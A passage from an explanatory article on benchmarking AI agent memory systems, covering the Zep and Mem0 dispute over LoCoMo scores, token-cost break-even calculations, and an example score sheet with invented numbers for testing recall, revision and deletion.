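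Zep later admitted an error in its calculation and corrected the score to 75.14%, without explaining the error in detail. Using the wrong denominator can inflate a score. For example, a hypothetical system with 1,155 right answers out of 1,540 scores 75%. Adding 139 right answers from the fifth category but still dividing by 1,540 raises the score to 84%.

Zep reports its corrected score as 75.14% ± 0.17. That margin can't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which would be about ±2.2 points for 1,540 independent questions and larger for questions drawn from only ten conversations. Zep also pointed out that, in Mem0's own paper, giving the model the full history beat every version of Mem0. That full-history control undercut Mem0's claim regardless of how Zep should have been configured.

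Scores have since risen, and the disagreement continues. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* gives 94.7% for Zep and 91.6% for Mem0, with the same instructions and grader. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) gives Mem0 92.5% and lists Zep's figure as a claim. Mem0 attributes most of the spread between published scores to the grading model, the answering model, and whether a system reranks its results. Hebb Mind, a rival project, reports that Mem0's public test code doesn't reproduce the 91.6% score.

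The amount of text retrieved also affects the score. On another page, Mem0 lists Zep's own published results for six settings, from 62% with the smallest retrieval to 83% with the largest. That 21-point range for one product is wider than most of the gaps the two companies have argued over. Neither company is a neutral judge, and both have changed their products since 2025. A team choosing between them should test both on its own histories, and ask each company to check the setup of its product first.

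### Building against reading

Suppose a customer's history is 100,000 tokens long and building a memory from it takes a million tokens of model input. That is a realistic ratio. Jiang and colleagues measured between 1.3 and 7.0 million tokens to build a memory for LoCoMo, depending on the system. If those figures cover all ten conversations, they are 6.5 to 35 times the length of the text. Afterward the model reads 5,000 tokens per query. After q queries the totals are:

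- Memory system: 1,000,000 + 5,000q
- Full history: 100,000q
- Plain retrieval: 5,000q

The memory system uses 95,000 fewer tokens per query than reading the full history, so it offsets its upfront million tokens after 1,000,000/95,000 = 10.5 queries and uses fewer tokens in total from the eleventh. Its total always stays a million tokens above that of plain retrieval, because both read the same amount per query. If the memory system needed only 2,000 tokens per query, its total would fall below that of plain retrieval after 334 queries.

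Discounts change the break-even point. If the provider charged a tenth of the normal price for cached history, rereading it would cost the equivalent of 10,000 tokens per query, and the memory would need 200 queries to break even. Building the memory with a cheaper model would lower that number.

Token counts should include every model call. LazyMem's small version passes only 213 tokens to the answering model on LongMemEval, but another model first has to read and edit the retrieved messages. The whole process averaged 41 seconds per question, against 30 for the 50-message search. Response time and build time should also be reported separately. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, MemoryOS took 32 seconds per answer, while answering from the full history took under two. A-MEM needed 15 hours to build.

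Accuracy still matters more than token use when mistakes are expensive. MERIT's measure of success gained per dollar combines the two, but a shop can also estimate what each error costs. At $8 per million input tokens, the million-token build costs $8, which is less than the $10 assumed earlier for one misdirected lamp.

### A score sheet for the shop

The example sheet below uses **invented numbers**. The shop has written 50 customer histories of about 100,000 tokens each, with four cases per history for each of the six abilities. Each row covers 200 cases and shows the percentage passed. As in MEME, a deletion case counts only if the system could give the address before the deletion.

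| Test | No memory | Needed evidence | Full history | Plain retrieval | Memory system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right text | 3 | 97 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Keeping it across sessions | 0 | 98 | 96 | 91 | 95 |
| Revising it after a change | 0 | 97 | 93 | 78 | 94 |
| Deleting it on request | 0 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 38 |
| Acting on it | 0 | 94 | 88 | 70 | 92 |
| Sharing it between agents | 0 | 96 | 90 | 80 | 95 |
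| **Average** | **0.5** | **96.7** | **92.8** | **84.0** | **85.0** |
| Tokens to build one memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| History tokens read per case | 0 | 500 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

On average, the memory system scores one point higher than plain retrieval, but it reveals the old address after 62% of deletion requests. This is probably because it deletes the original message but keeps the notes it made from that message. The model passes 98% of these cases when given the needed evidence, so the fault is in the memory store. Plain retrieval, which has no derived notes, passes 92%. Plain retrieval is weak on acting, where it passes 70%, compared with 88% with the full history.

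An average can hide more than this when the rows differ in size. Mem0 reports 92.5% overall on LoCoMo but 72.7% on the 96 questions (of 1,540) that need general knowledge. If the shop had pooled 1,000 easy finding questions with 20 deletion cases, the memory system could have failed every deletion and still scored 94%.

The shop should therefore set a minimum for each row before it runs the test. For deletion it might allow no failures, though even 200 passes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. It should be cautious about small differences, since the 3-point gap in the finding row could easily be chance. With six rows and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%, so a row that barely shows a difference is worth rerunning on new histories.

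With these numbers, neither the memory system nor plain retrieval is ready. The full history does better than both on average, and for a customer who asks ten questions or fewer it also costs less than building a memory. The shop could use the full history for those customers and fix deletion in the memory system for the rest, for example by rebuilding a customer's memory after each deletion request. It would then have to rerun all six rows on histories that the developers haven't seen, because a change to deletion can break revision, and add the tokens for each rebuild to the cost.
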